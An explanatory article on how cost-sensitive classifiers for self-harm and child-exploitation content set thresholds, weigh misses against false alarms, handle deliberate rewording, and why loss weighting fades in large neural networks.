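# Cost-sensitive classifiers for harmful content and their robustness to deliberate rewording

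## What harmful-content classifiers do and how they fail

A content classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how well a text fits a harmful category, such as sexual content involving minors or self-harm. Online platforms and AI companies handle far more text than any staff could read, so they use classifiers to screen it. Engineers call a classifier a guard model when it screens the messages people send to a chatbot or the chatbot's replies.

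Classifiers make two kinds of error. A miss (false negative) is harmful text that the classifier lets through, and a false alarm (false positive) is harmless text that it flags. In child safety and suicide prevention, developers often treat a miss as the worse error and train or tune the classifier to match, which makes it cost-sensitive. This choice implies a cost ratio, which is how many times worse a miss is considered than a false alarm. A higher ratio leads to more flags, some of which catch harmful text that would otherwise be missed. It is much less clear how far this helps against rewording, where a person changes the words of a message but keeps what it conveys to its intended reader.

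### From text to action

If a user tells a chatbot that they have been thinking about suicide, software can pass the message to a guard model, which scores it for harm before the chatbot's reply appears. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact guard model that the Singapore government uses. An OpenAI embedding model turns the message into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small network turns those numbers into scores between 0 and 1 for six kinds of harm, plus an overall score for "unsafe". The operator flags the message if its score is above a threshold, which Tan and colleagues set at 0.5 in their tests.

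Deciding what to do about a flagged message is separate from flagging it. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. A developer can filter the message, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account.

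The user in the example would most likely be shown a crisis resource. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier that triggers a crisis banner. They knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a human helper.

OpenAI bans accounts involved in child exploitation and, where there is apparent child sexual abuse material, reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives such reports. According to OpenAI's child-safety figures for the first half of 2025, NCMEC reviews each report and sends it to law enforcement. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* states that the company's staff review all flagged content by hand before reporting it and report only what they confirm,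 which came to 516 reports in 2025.

OpenAI, too, has human experts review potential abuse, but it says they review only what a classifier has flagged. Reviewers can therefore correct false alarms, but they don't see the abuse that the classifier misses.

### Counting the errors

The table below shows how a hypothetical classifier would sort one million messages. Here "harmful" means only that a message belongs to the category, which can include messages from people who have done nothing wrong, such as someone disclosing suicidal thoughts.

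| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 9,995 (false alarms) | 10,445 |
| Not flagged | 50 (misses) | 989,505 | 989,555 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates come out of these counts:

- Prevalence is the share of all texts that are harmful: 500 in a million, or 0.05%.
- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags: 450 of 500, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 9,995 of 999,500, or 1%.
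- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful: 450 of 10,445, or 4.3%.

The classifier catches nine in ten harmful messages and wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless ones, but about 96% of its flags are wrong because harmful messages are so rare. There are 1,999 harmless messages for every harmful one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while keeping recall the same would raise precision to 31%. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

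The table's prevalence is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The same page has a better-known estimate, that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This counts users rather than messages, so someone who sends hundreds of messages in a week counts once if a single conversation qualifies. Using 0.15% as the prevalence of messages in the table would give a precision of 12%, nearly three times too high. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare. The number of people is still large, at over 1.35 million a week when NPR's *She told no one about her agony except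 ChatGPT* applies the 0.15% to the 900 million users that OpenAI cites.

Rarity also makes some common measures useless. A classifier that flagged nothing would classify 99.95% of the messages in the table correctly. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in OpenAI's audits of its human annotators. On a random sample, agreement between annotator and auditor could look arbitrarily high because nearly everything was harmless. Recall alone is misleading too, because it doesn't penalize flagging harmless text. LionGuard 2 scored 100 on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only unsafe prompts, but a classifier that flagged every text would get the same score.

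Most classifiers add up evidence on a scale called log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability that the text is harmful. On this scale, a probability of 0.5 is 0, 0.9 is about 2.2, and the prevalence in the table, 0.0005, is about −7.6. The classifier in the table flags 90% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones, so a harmful message is 90 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. The natural logarithm of 90 is 4.5, so a flag raises the log-odds from −7.6 to −3.1. This converts back to a probability of 4.3%, the same precision as before. The scale is useful because one can account for a change in prevalence or in the cost ratio by adding or subtracting a number.

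A classifier's score is a probability of harm only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that one in five texts with a score of 0.2 is harmful. A classifier calibrated on one stream of text may not be calibrated on another. Tan and colleagues trained LionGuard 2 on a mix in which 13% of the texts were unsafe. In traffic where harm is a hundred times rarer, a text scored 0.5 by a model trained on that mix would be far less than 50% likely to be harmful, unless the scores were adjusted. Updates to a model can also upset its calibration. OpenAI keeps upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that policies based on the scores may need recalibration.

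### Categories and severity levels

Counting a classifier's misses requires a definition of what it should catch. OpenAI's 2023 taxonomy, now mainly of historical interest, graded sexual content from S0 to S3. S0 was medical and educational material, which Markov and colleagues did not treat as undesired. S1 was erotic content with nothing illegal in it, S2 was depictions of acts that could be illegal in real life, and S3 was sexual content involving minors, which the model scored separately. Self-harm was a single category, defined as content that graphically describes self-harm or shows support for it. That definition does not obviously cover a person who says they intend to hurt themselves.

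OpenAI later filled that gap. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists three self-harm categories: a general one for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, one for speakers who say they are harming themselves or intend to, and one for instructions and encouragement. A separate category covers sexual content that includes anyone under 18, for which the model accepts only text. OpenAI reports accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On public test data, the model scored 0.872 for sexual content involving minors, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. These scores depend on how common harmful texts are in the test set, so they do not carry over to live traffic, where precision would probably be lower.

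LionGuard 2 directly grades self-harm content at two levels. Level 1 is ideation, which includes suicidal thoughts and encouragement of self-harm. Level 2 is action, meaning self-harm or a suicide attempt that is under way or imminent. The network outputs one probability that a text reaches at least Level 1 and another that it reaches Level 2. Any text at Level 2 also counts as Level 1, so the second probability should never exceed the first.

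LionGuard 2's levels for sexual content, "not for minors" and "not for all ages", describe who may suitably read a text, not who appears in it. The taxonomy has no level for sexual content about children. When Tan and colleagues compared their system with others, they merged OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors into their general sexual category. A good score in that category therefore doesn't show whether the system detects child exploitation.

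Severity levels are not standard across systems either. OpenAI's intent category includes people who are harming themselves now, which LionGuard 2's definitions place at Level 2, but Tan and colleagues mapped the whole category to Level 1. Grading harms by severity is also a separate choice from applying a severity weight, a multiplier that makes errors on graver content count for more. Tan and colleagues graded harms but gave equal weight in training to the parts of the network that score each category.

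### What each error costs

Missing harmful content is a serious concern because the resulting loss can be irreversible. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29, had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that her parents, closest friend and therapist didn't know about, according to NPR. For someone in that position, the chatbot conversation may be the only place where a warning sign appears. A flagged account can also lead to a child who is currently being abused. OpenAI sends NCMEC supplementary reports in cases that include ongoing sexual abuse.

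Companies respond to misses by moving thresholds. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that content it should have blocked usually got through because the classifier underestimated its severity, and that it is tuning the thresholds. It acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

Catching a message helps only as much as the action that follows. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person with suicidal intent needs a connection to a human trained in risk assessment. If a flag only produces a banner, a person whose message is missed loses only the benefit of that banner, which may be small.

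A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers an unneeded banner, but a wrongful report of child exploitation can cause an innocent person to lose their account and bring them to the attention of the police. Human review before reporting is the main protection against this. Poor-quality reports also take investigators away from real cases. One aim of OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* is to make reports more actionable and reduce investigators' workload.

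Classifiers can also wrongly flag survivors and peer supporters. A person who describes the abuse they suffered as a child, or who tells a forum how they stopped hurting themselves, uses many of the same words as the content the classifier is meant to catch. OpenAI acknowledges that a chatbot's refusal or safety-aware reply can similarly trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Blocking could plausibly drive survivors and support groups into silence, but this is an inference from the overlap in wording, not a measured effect. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people may suffer harm within the mental health system when clinicians label them high-risk after their acute distress has passed. They add that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation in a crisis may harm the user by abandoning them.

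Reviewers' time is the easiest cost to measure. In the table, a reviewer would open about 23 flagged messages for each harmful one, and at two minutes a message, reviewing them all would take nearly 350 hours. Operators can ease this burden by using the classifier's scores to rank flagged messages as well as to select them. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to a Google service that ranks images and video this way. The costs of both kinds of error depend heavily on the action taken, so one classifier may need a low threshold for showing a helpline and a high one for reporting a user. A simple formula relates each threshold to its cost ratio.

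### Evasion and indirect speech

The 50 misses in the table could come from two different groups. Some people word a message so that the classifier will not flag it. OpenAI describes users who try to coax its models into producing sexual stories about minors, and these users have good reason to reword their requests after a refusal. Other people are in distress but do not say so outright. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast explicit statements of suicidal thoughts with implicit signals that are harder to detect, such as feeling like a burden or cut off from others. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses messages that may look ordinary on their own but mean something else after earlier signs of distress.

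Misses from people who speak indirectly and from evaders look the same in the counts, but the two groups respond differently when the operator changes something. Suppose each group accounts for 25 of the 50 misses, and a lower threshold catches 20 from each. Next month, the people who speak indirectly will write much as they did before, and the classifier will again catch about 20 of their messages. The evaders will have noticed the blocks, and some will give up while others reword their messages until they pass. Last month's measured recall will therefore overstate the current recall.

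An evader is anyone who changes their wording because of the classifier, whatever their motive. Evaders are therefore not always abusers, nor are indirect speakers always people in need. Some people in crisis also hide from the classifier on purpose. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many users avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and they cite the writer Django Ellenhorn's account of using a false pretext to get past a chatbot's safeguards while he was suicidal. Ellenhorn was an evader by this definition, but he needed help rather than a ban.

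## How the costs of errors set the decision threshold

An operator who can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can calculate the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule, which follows from comparing the expected loss from flagging a message with the expected loss from letting it through.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, which gives an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

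p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold equals 1/(1 + cost ratio). It is 0.5 when the two errors cost the same, 0.05 when the cost ratio is 19, and 0.01 when the ratio is 99. In log-odds, the threshold is minus the natural logarithm of the cost ratio, so it moves from 0 to about −2.9 as the ratio goes from 1 to 19.

With a threshold of 0.05, an operator will knowingly flag some messages that are 95% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the parallel example of a bank that refuses a large card payment, though it is most likely legitimate, because fraud would cause such a large loss.

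The short formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. In Elkan's full version, C_FN is the cost of missing a harmful message minus the cost of flagging it. If a flag only produces a banner, that difference may be small, and the threshold should then be high. If flagging a harmful message did no good, the best policy would be to flag nothing. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. A moderation team would make this mistake if it counted review time as a cost of false alarms only, since reviewers spend time on correct flags too.

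The rule needs calibrated scores because it compares a probability with a ratio of costs, but many guard models' scores are not well calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for several such models. Even the better models averaged above 10%, and several were 90% to 100% confident in most of their predictions. When scores cluster at the extremes like this, lowering the threshold on the raw scores from 0.5 to 0.05 may add very few flags.

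Engineers can recalibrate the scores, or skip the formula and use labelled examples to find the threshold with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that this search only requires the classifier to rank messages well. In the experiments in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-Sensitive* (Sheng and Ling, 2006), it almost always produced a lower total cost than the theoretical threshold did. The labelled examples must contain a realistic proportion of harmful messages, or the search will choose a threshold suited to traffic unlike what the classifier will handle.

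### Comparing two settings

Suppose a platform handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its engineers are considering two thresholds for the same classifier, a higher one (setting A) and a lower one (setting B).

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 3% |
| Misses | 300 | 100 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 29,970 |
| Precision | 12.3% | 2.9% |

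B catches 200 more harmful messages than A but raises 24,975 more false alarms, or about 125 for each additional catch. B is therefore better only if a miss costs more than about 125 times as much as a false alarm.

Elkan's rule gives the same result. Moving from A to B adds 25,175 flags, of which 200, or 0.8%, are correct. The threshold for a cost ratio of 125 is 1/126, which is also 0.8%. B's overall precision is much higher, at 2.9%, because it includes the easier cases that A already catches. An operator who looked only at overall precision would underestimate how many false flags come with the last 200 catches.

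The cost ratio can determine whether a setting is worth using. If a miss costs as much as 19 false alarms, A's errors cost the equivalent of 10,695 false alarms and B's cost 31,870. Switching the classifier off would cost 19,000, since it would miss all 1,000 harmful messages. At this ratio, B is worse than having no classifier, despite its 90% recall. At a ratio of 1,000, B's errors cost less than half as much as A's.

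If the only harm from a false alarm is the time spent reviewing it, and each review takes two minutes, then each additional harmful message caught in B takes a little over four hours of reviewers' time. Many people would think that worthwhile if it might lead to finding a child who is being abused, but far fewer would if it only led to a banner being shown. If every flagged message were reported to the police without human review, each additional harmful message found would come with about 125 wrongful reports.

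The calculation assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful. This assumption fails when reviewers run out of time, because a team that can read only 10,000 messages gains nothing from a queue of 30,870 unless it reads the highest-scoring ones first.

### Capping an error instead of pricing it

Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, acknowledge that assigning costs to errors is sometimes "difficult or immoral". Few people, for example, would be willing to say how many false alarms a missed case of child abuse is worth. The main alternative to assigning costs is Neyman-Pearson classification, in which the operator caps one error rate and minimises the other. A child-safety team could decide to miss at most 10% of harmful messages and raise as few false alarms as possible, and so choose B over A. A team with few reviewers could instead cap the false-positive rate at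 0.5% and choose A.

This approach is useful when people won't assign a cost to a harm but can agree on a tolerable miss rate, perhaps because a regulator has set one. It still involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Feng and colleagues show that the ideal version of either method flags a message when the same probability exceeds some threshold, so every cap corresponds to some cost ratio. A team that prefers B to A because of its 10% cap is acting as if a miss were at least as bad as 125 false alarms. Working out the implied ratio is a good way to check that a cap is sensible.

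The two methods respond differently when prevalence changes. In a worked example in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), one class became twice as common as the other. The error rate stayed at 5% under the method that capped it, but reached 25.7% under the method that minimised total errors.

A classifier that keeps its error rate under a cap on a sample of labelled messages may still exceed the cap in use. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and for each chose the threshold that just kept the sample's error rate within 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. In *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, Huang (2026) attributes a similar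 shortfall to over-optimism, the bias that comes from judging a classifier on the data used to build it.

Tong and colleagues' solution, the umbrella algorithm, holds out some harmful examples from training. The classifier scores them, and the algorithm uses their ranking to choose a threshold low enough that the true miss rate will probably stay under the cap. The lowest threshold it can choose is the lowest of these scores. With n examples, the probability that the true miss rate at that threshold still exceeds a cap α is at most (1 − α)^n. Being 95% sure of a miss rate below 5% therefore takes at least 59 examples, while a 1% cap takes 299 and a 0.1% cap takes 2,995. Because the method uses only the order of the scores, it also works with a badly calibrated guard model.

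The guarantee holds only if future harmful messages resemble the ones set aside, so it doesn't cover messages that people have since reworded to avoid the classifier.

The number of confirmed cases also limits how strict a cap on the miss rate can be. With 1,000 harmful examples and a cap of 0.01%, the umbrella algorithm could give only about 10% confidence that the cap is met. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) study caps this strict, where the allowed miss rate is below one divided by the number of known harmful examples. They argue that heavier cost weights don't help when harmful and harmless examples overlap, because the weights give no way to estimate how far the next harmful case might fall outside the range seen so far. Their method estimates this margin using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. It compared favourably with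 existing methods on four real data sets, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about the rarest scores that they call optimistic. Claims of a near-zero miss rate therefore need either very many confirmed cases or strong assumptions about unseen ones.

Capping misses can also push false alarms to an unacceptable level. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, show the general problem on data about criminal reoffending, where capping one error rate at 25% left the other well above 25%. They propose two thresholds and leave the cases between them undecided. Their method caps both error rates among the decided cases and leaves as few cases undecided as it can. On a platform, software could act on the highest scores and let the lowest through, while people reviewed the rest. The review queue could be very long if the classifier separates harmful from harmless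 text poorly.

### Costs that depend on severity

Missing imminent self-harm is worse than missing suicidal ideation, but a single cost ratio assigns every miss the same cost. Elkan's rule extends to severity levels like those in LionGuard 2. The operator calculates the expected cost of each possible decision by multiplying the probability of each severity level by the cost of making that decision at that level and adding up the results, then picks the decision with the lowest total.

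Suppose a false alarm has a cost of 1, missing ideation a cost of 19 and missing imminent self-harm a cost of 200. One message has a 4% chance of being ideation and no chance of being imminent self-harm. The expected cost is 0.04 × 19 = 0.76 for letting it through and 0.96 for flagging it, so the operator should let it through. A second message has a 2% chance of being ideation and a 0.5% chance of being imminent self-harm. Its expected cost is 0.02 × 19 + 0.005 × 200 = 1.38 if let through and 0.975 if flagged, so the operator should flag it. The second message is less likely than the first to be harmful at all (2.5% against 4%). No threshold on a single "unsafe" score could get both decisions right, because it would have to flag the lower score and pass the higher one.

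The same calculation works with more than two decisions, such as showing a banner, sending the content to human review and reporting it, as long as each decision has its own costs. If nobody will set the costs, Tong and colleagues suggest capping the error rate for the most serious level first, then for the next. Each cap needs its own confirmed examples, which may be scarcest at the most serious level.

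The cost of an error can differ for every example. A missed card fraud costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the bank can justify refusing a large payment at a lower probability of fraud than a small one. Moderators have no such figure for a message, so they have to estimate the cost of an error as well as the probability of harm.

### Weighing errors by how clear-cut they are

One way to estimate a cost for each example is to measure how far human annotators agree on it. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, ICML 2026) uses such costs to calculate normalized excess cost (NEC), which is the total cost of the examples a classifier gets wrong divided by the total cost of all examples. If every example has the same cost, NEC equals the error rate.

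When annotators vote, Kang and Mussmann set an example's cost to the absolute value of ln((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)). The cost is 2.4 if all ten annotators agree and 0.34 if they split six to four, so a mistake on the unanimous example counts about seven times as much.

They tested this on Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments that annotators judged for toxicity. A simple model based on word frequencies got 5.3% of the comments wrong but had an NEC of only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments the annotators disagreed about. Setting the threshold by Elkan's rule barely changed the NEC on these comments.

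A team worried about misses might instead use F2, a score that combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. On Jigsaw, F2 and NEC ranked methods in essentially unrelated ways, with a rank correlation of 0.02 between NEC and 1 − F2. F2 gives more weight to the harmful class, while NEC gives more weight to clear-cut examples of either class, and toxic comments tended to be more ambiguous. A method that catches many borderline toxic comments can therefore raise its F2 while barely lowering its NEC, and its NEC can get worse if it also flags clearly harmless comments. The ordinary error rate, by contrast, had a correlation with NEC of at least about 0.95 across the data sets.

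Like plain accuracy, NEC can make a useless classifier look good when harm is rare. One model in Kang and Mussmann's experiments ended up giving nearly every Jigsaw comment the same label and had an NEC of 97%. Giving every comment the opposite label would therefore produce an NEC of about 3%. Since most of the comments are harmless, that label would be "harmless", so a classifier that flags nothing would score about 3%.

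For self-harm and child exploitation, the larger problem is that agreement among annotators doesn't measure severity. Annotators may disagree about an indirect sign of suicidal intent because it is indirect, and if costs were based on their votes, missing it would count as a minor error. Kang and Mussmann warn that calling ambiguous cases "low-cost" could excuse poor performance for groups underrepresented among annotators. Their formula also works with costs from other sources, so a child-safety team could use severity levels instead of votes.

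### Bad ranking and badly placed thresholds

A classifier can miss harmful text because it scores that text below harmless text, or because the operator has put the threshold in the wrong place. An audit of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for platforms, contains a clear case of a misplaced threshold (Tuzhykov, 2026, in *SITO*). The audit covered six harms: payment fraud, recruitment of people to move stolen money, social engineering, romance scams, gambling harm and bullying. It did not cover self-harm or sexual exploitation.

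Tuzhykov used language models to write 2,332 test cases, 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. Many of the harmless cases were deliberately difficult, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning or a harmful message with only its harmful elements removed. A case counted as flagged if the service recommended any action, such as sending it to a moderator. On the English cases, the service had a recall of 88.6% and a false-positive rate of 1.3%. At those rates, it would miss 114 of the 1,000 harmful messages in the earlier example and raise about 13,000 false alarms, for a precision of 6.4%. Ordinary traffic contains fewer harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, so precision in practice could be higher.

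In the gambling-harm category, every harmful English case received a higher risk score than every harmless one, so the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one) was 1.000. Some score threshold would have separated the test cases perfectly, but the service's recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful cases while flagging no harmless ones. The vendor needed to change how it turned scores into actions, since more training could hardly have improved the ranking on these cases.

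For payment fraud, by contrast, the area under the curve was 0.959, so some harmless messages scored higher than harmful ones and no threshold could have removed every error. The service missed 15.1% of the harmful cases and raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold might still have helped, but lowering it beyond some point would have caused false alarms.

Overall recall can't show whether the messages a system missed scored just under the threshold or far below it. Across all languages, the service flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports from third parties about harm in progress. Tuzhykov sent those reports without the special settings the service offers for them. Outside researchers can't check how close the missed reports came to the threshold, because the vendor keeps the individual responses confidential.

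The headline figures warrant caution. Recall fell to 67.9% on a small set of English cases written by a language model that had not written the main set, although only 28 of those cases were harmful. Decisions also changed between runs for 3.2% of cases over three runs. ImproveIT Solutions, a company that the vendor engaged for the study, commissioned and paid for the audit. Tuzhykov states that the vendor could correct factual errors but had no editorial control.

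The difference between ranking and threshold placement also matters for evasion. If rewording lowers a harmful message's score only slightly, a lower threshold may still catch it with a modest increase in harmless messages flagged. If the reworded message scores below most harmless messages, the operator can catch it only by flagging most harmless messages too.

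## What weighting missed harm does during training

Engineers can penalize misses more heavily during training instead of lowering the threshold afterward. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labelled examples. Multiplying the loss on harmful examples by a weight w increases the penalty for missing them. In theory, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold, but in a large neural network the effect can shrink as training goes on and sometimes disappears.

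### The ideal case

Most classifiers train on a loss called cross-entropy. If a model gives a text the score s, the weighted version of this loss is

- −w ln s if the text is harmful
- −ln(1 − s) if it is harmless

With w = 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With w = 19, a harmful text that the classifier scores at 0.1 adds about 44 to the loss instead of 2.3, while the loss on harmless texts stays the same.

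Now take a group of texts that look alike to the model, and suppose a share η of them is harmful. The average loss on the group is −wη ln s − (1 − η) ln(1 − s). Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives wη/s = (1 − η)/(1 − s), so the score with the lowest loss is

s = wη / (wη + 1 − η)

Without a weight, the ideal score is η itself. With a weight of 19, a text with a 5% chance of being harmful gets a score of 0.5, and one with a 1% chance gets 0.16. The change is simpler in log-odds:

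ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(η/(1 − η)) + ln w

Giving missed harm a weight of w during training adds ln w to the predicted log-odds that a text is harmful. For a weight of 19, this adds 2.9. Elkan's rule lowers the log-odds threshold by the same amount when the cost ratio is 19. A classifier trained with w = 19 and a probability threshold of 0.5 therefore flags the same texts as an unweighted one with a threshold of 0.05.

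In the ideal case, weighting adds the same number to every text's log-odds, which leaves their order unchanged, so a reworded message that scored below most harmless ones still does. A team can also apply the same cost ratio twice by mistake. If one engineer trains with w = 19 and another then lowers the threshold to 0.05 because misses are 19 times as bad as false alarms, the system behaves as if the cost ratio were 19 × 19 = 361.

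Scores from a weighted model are too high to read as probabilities. Solving the formula for η corrects them:

η = s / (s + w(1 − s))

A score of 0.9 from a model trained with w = 19 corresponds to a 32% chance of harm.

Engineers often choose the weight w to balance the classes rather than to reflect the costs of errors. If a tenth of the training examples are harmful, they set w = 9 so that both classes have the same total weight. On traffic like the training data, this treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone thinks it is.

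All of this assumes that the model can give every group of texts its ideal score. A simple model, such as one that adds up a number for each word, usually can't. It has to get some examples wrong, and the weight influences which ones. Weighting can therefore change the order of the texts as well as their scores, and the new order may be better or worse.

### Why large networks ignore the weight

A large network often has enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. Once it does, the training data no longer presents the tradeoff between misses and false alarms that the weight was meant to influence. The loss is still slightly above zero, and further training can reduce it by making the network's scores more extreme.

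A toy model shows how the weight's effect on the decision boundary shrinks during training. Suppose each text has a single feature x, and the training set has one harmful example at x = 1 and one harmless example at x = −1. The model's log-odds are ax + b, and a and b start at zero. Without a weight, the boundary between flagging and not flagging sits at the midpoint, x = 0. With a weight of w = 19 on the harmful example, b rises to about 1.5 and stays there, while a keeps growing. The boundary is at −b/a. When a reaches 3, the boundary is halfway between the midpoint and the harmless example, so the model flags many more texts than it would without the weight. When a reaches 15, the boundary is only a tenth of the way from the midpoint to the harmless example. The weight still adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, but that amount matters less as the scores grow.

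The midpoint in this example is the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights do not move this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 19 has the same effect on the loss as including it 19 times, and 18 extra copies in the same place do not change which examples are nearest to the boundary. Earlier theorists had proved that linear classifiers trained on cross-entropy move towards this boundary once the data are separable, with or without weights. For deeper networks the proofs need further assumptions, so most of the evidence is experimental.

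### How quickly the effect fades

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) describes an image network trained to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The weights on the two classes ranged from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, a network with a heavier weight on dogs labelled more of the test images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or full passes through the training data, most of the weights made no visible difference to the share of images labelled as dogs.

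The networks also tended to agree about individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks with the same weight but different random starting points. The method raises the first figure, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, changing the weight seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point did.

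The same thing happened with text, but more slowly. Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. The weight would therefore probably still affect a BERT-based content classifier trained for that long, by an amount that depends on when training stops.

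This makes the correction formula unreliable. Suppose a team trains with w = 19, but the weight adds only 1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. A text scored 0.5 then has a 27% chance of being harmful, yet the formula gives 5%. Recalibrating the scores on labelled examples kept out of training avoids the problem, because it doesn't require knowing how much of the weight's effect remains.

Noisy labels do not seem to prevent the effect of the weights from fading. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the network still fitted all of them and the weights had little effect. This matters for moderation data, where annotators make mistakes and disagree.

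Some training choices preserve part of the weighting's effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, does so, probably because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not preserve the effect, although it often serves the same purpose as L2 regularisation. Stopping training early preserves some of the effect, as does batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers. Byrd and Lipton could not establish why batch normalisation helps. They object to relying on any of these methods because the strength of the weight then depends on a setting unrelated to the cost of errors. However, their BERT runs left out weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularisation that the standard recipe includes, so ordinary fine-tuning may preserve more of the effect than they found.

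*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) is a small replication with largely the same result. Vo trained on the same cat and dog images with weights from 1:128 to 128:1, and by about epoch 230 every model labelled roughly half of the test images as dogs, which was the correct share. L2 regularisation again restored some of the effect of weighting, but only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. When one animal was up to 16 times as common as the other, weighting didn't correct the imbalance, with or without regularisation. Weighting did correct a 10:1 imbalance on a toy problem with two features, even for a small neural network, so its effect doesn't always fade. Vo ran each image experiment only three times. He also tested weighting against a change in the mix of images, but every model performed at about chance level,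 so that test provides almost no evidence either way.

None of these experiments used self-harm or grooming text, so applying their results to classifiers for that content is an inference. A good test on such text would compare a weighted and an unweighted classifier at the same false-positive rate. If both used a threshold of 0.5, the weighted classifier would probably have higher recall, but lowering the unweighted one's threshold could achieve much of the same gain.

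### Losses that keep the effect

Cross-entropy loses the weight because of how its loss shrinks for confident, correct answers. Let m be the log-odds a model gives to the correct label. For large m the loss is about e^(−m), and multiplying this by w has the same effect as reducing m by ln w, a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues replace this part of the curve with one that falls more slowly:

loss = 1 / (m − β + 1)^α when m is at least β

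This polynomially tailed loss switches to an ordinary loss below β. The weight in effect divides m by w^(1/α) instead of subtracting from it, so the weight's influence doesn't fade as m grows. In the toy model with α = 1, the harmful example ends up ∛w times as far from the boundary as the harmless one. For w = 19, that is 2.7 times as far, and the ratio stays the same however long training continues.

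Wang and colleagues tested the weighted polynomial loss on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and on a small set of celebrity portraits in which some combinations of hair colour and sex were rare. They trained every network until it classified all the training images correctly. The weighted polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy on both tasks, by up to 9% in test accuracy. When they stopped training early instead, weights helped both losses, and the polynomial loss was significantly better only on the cat and dog images.

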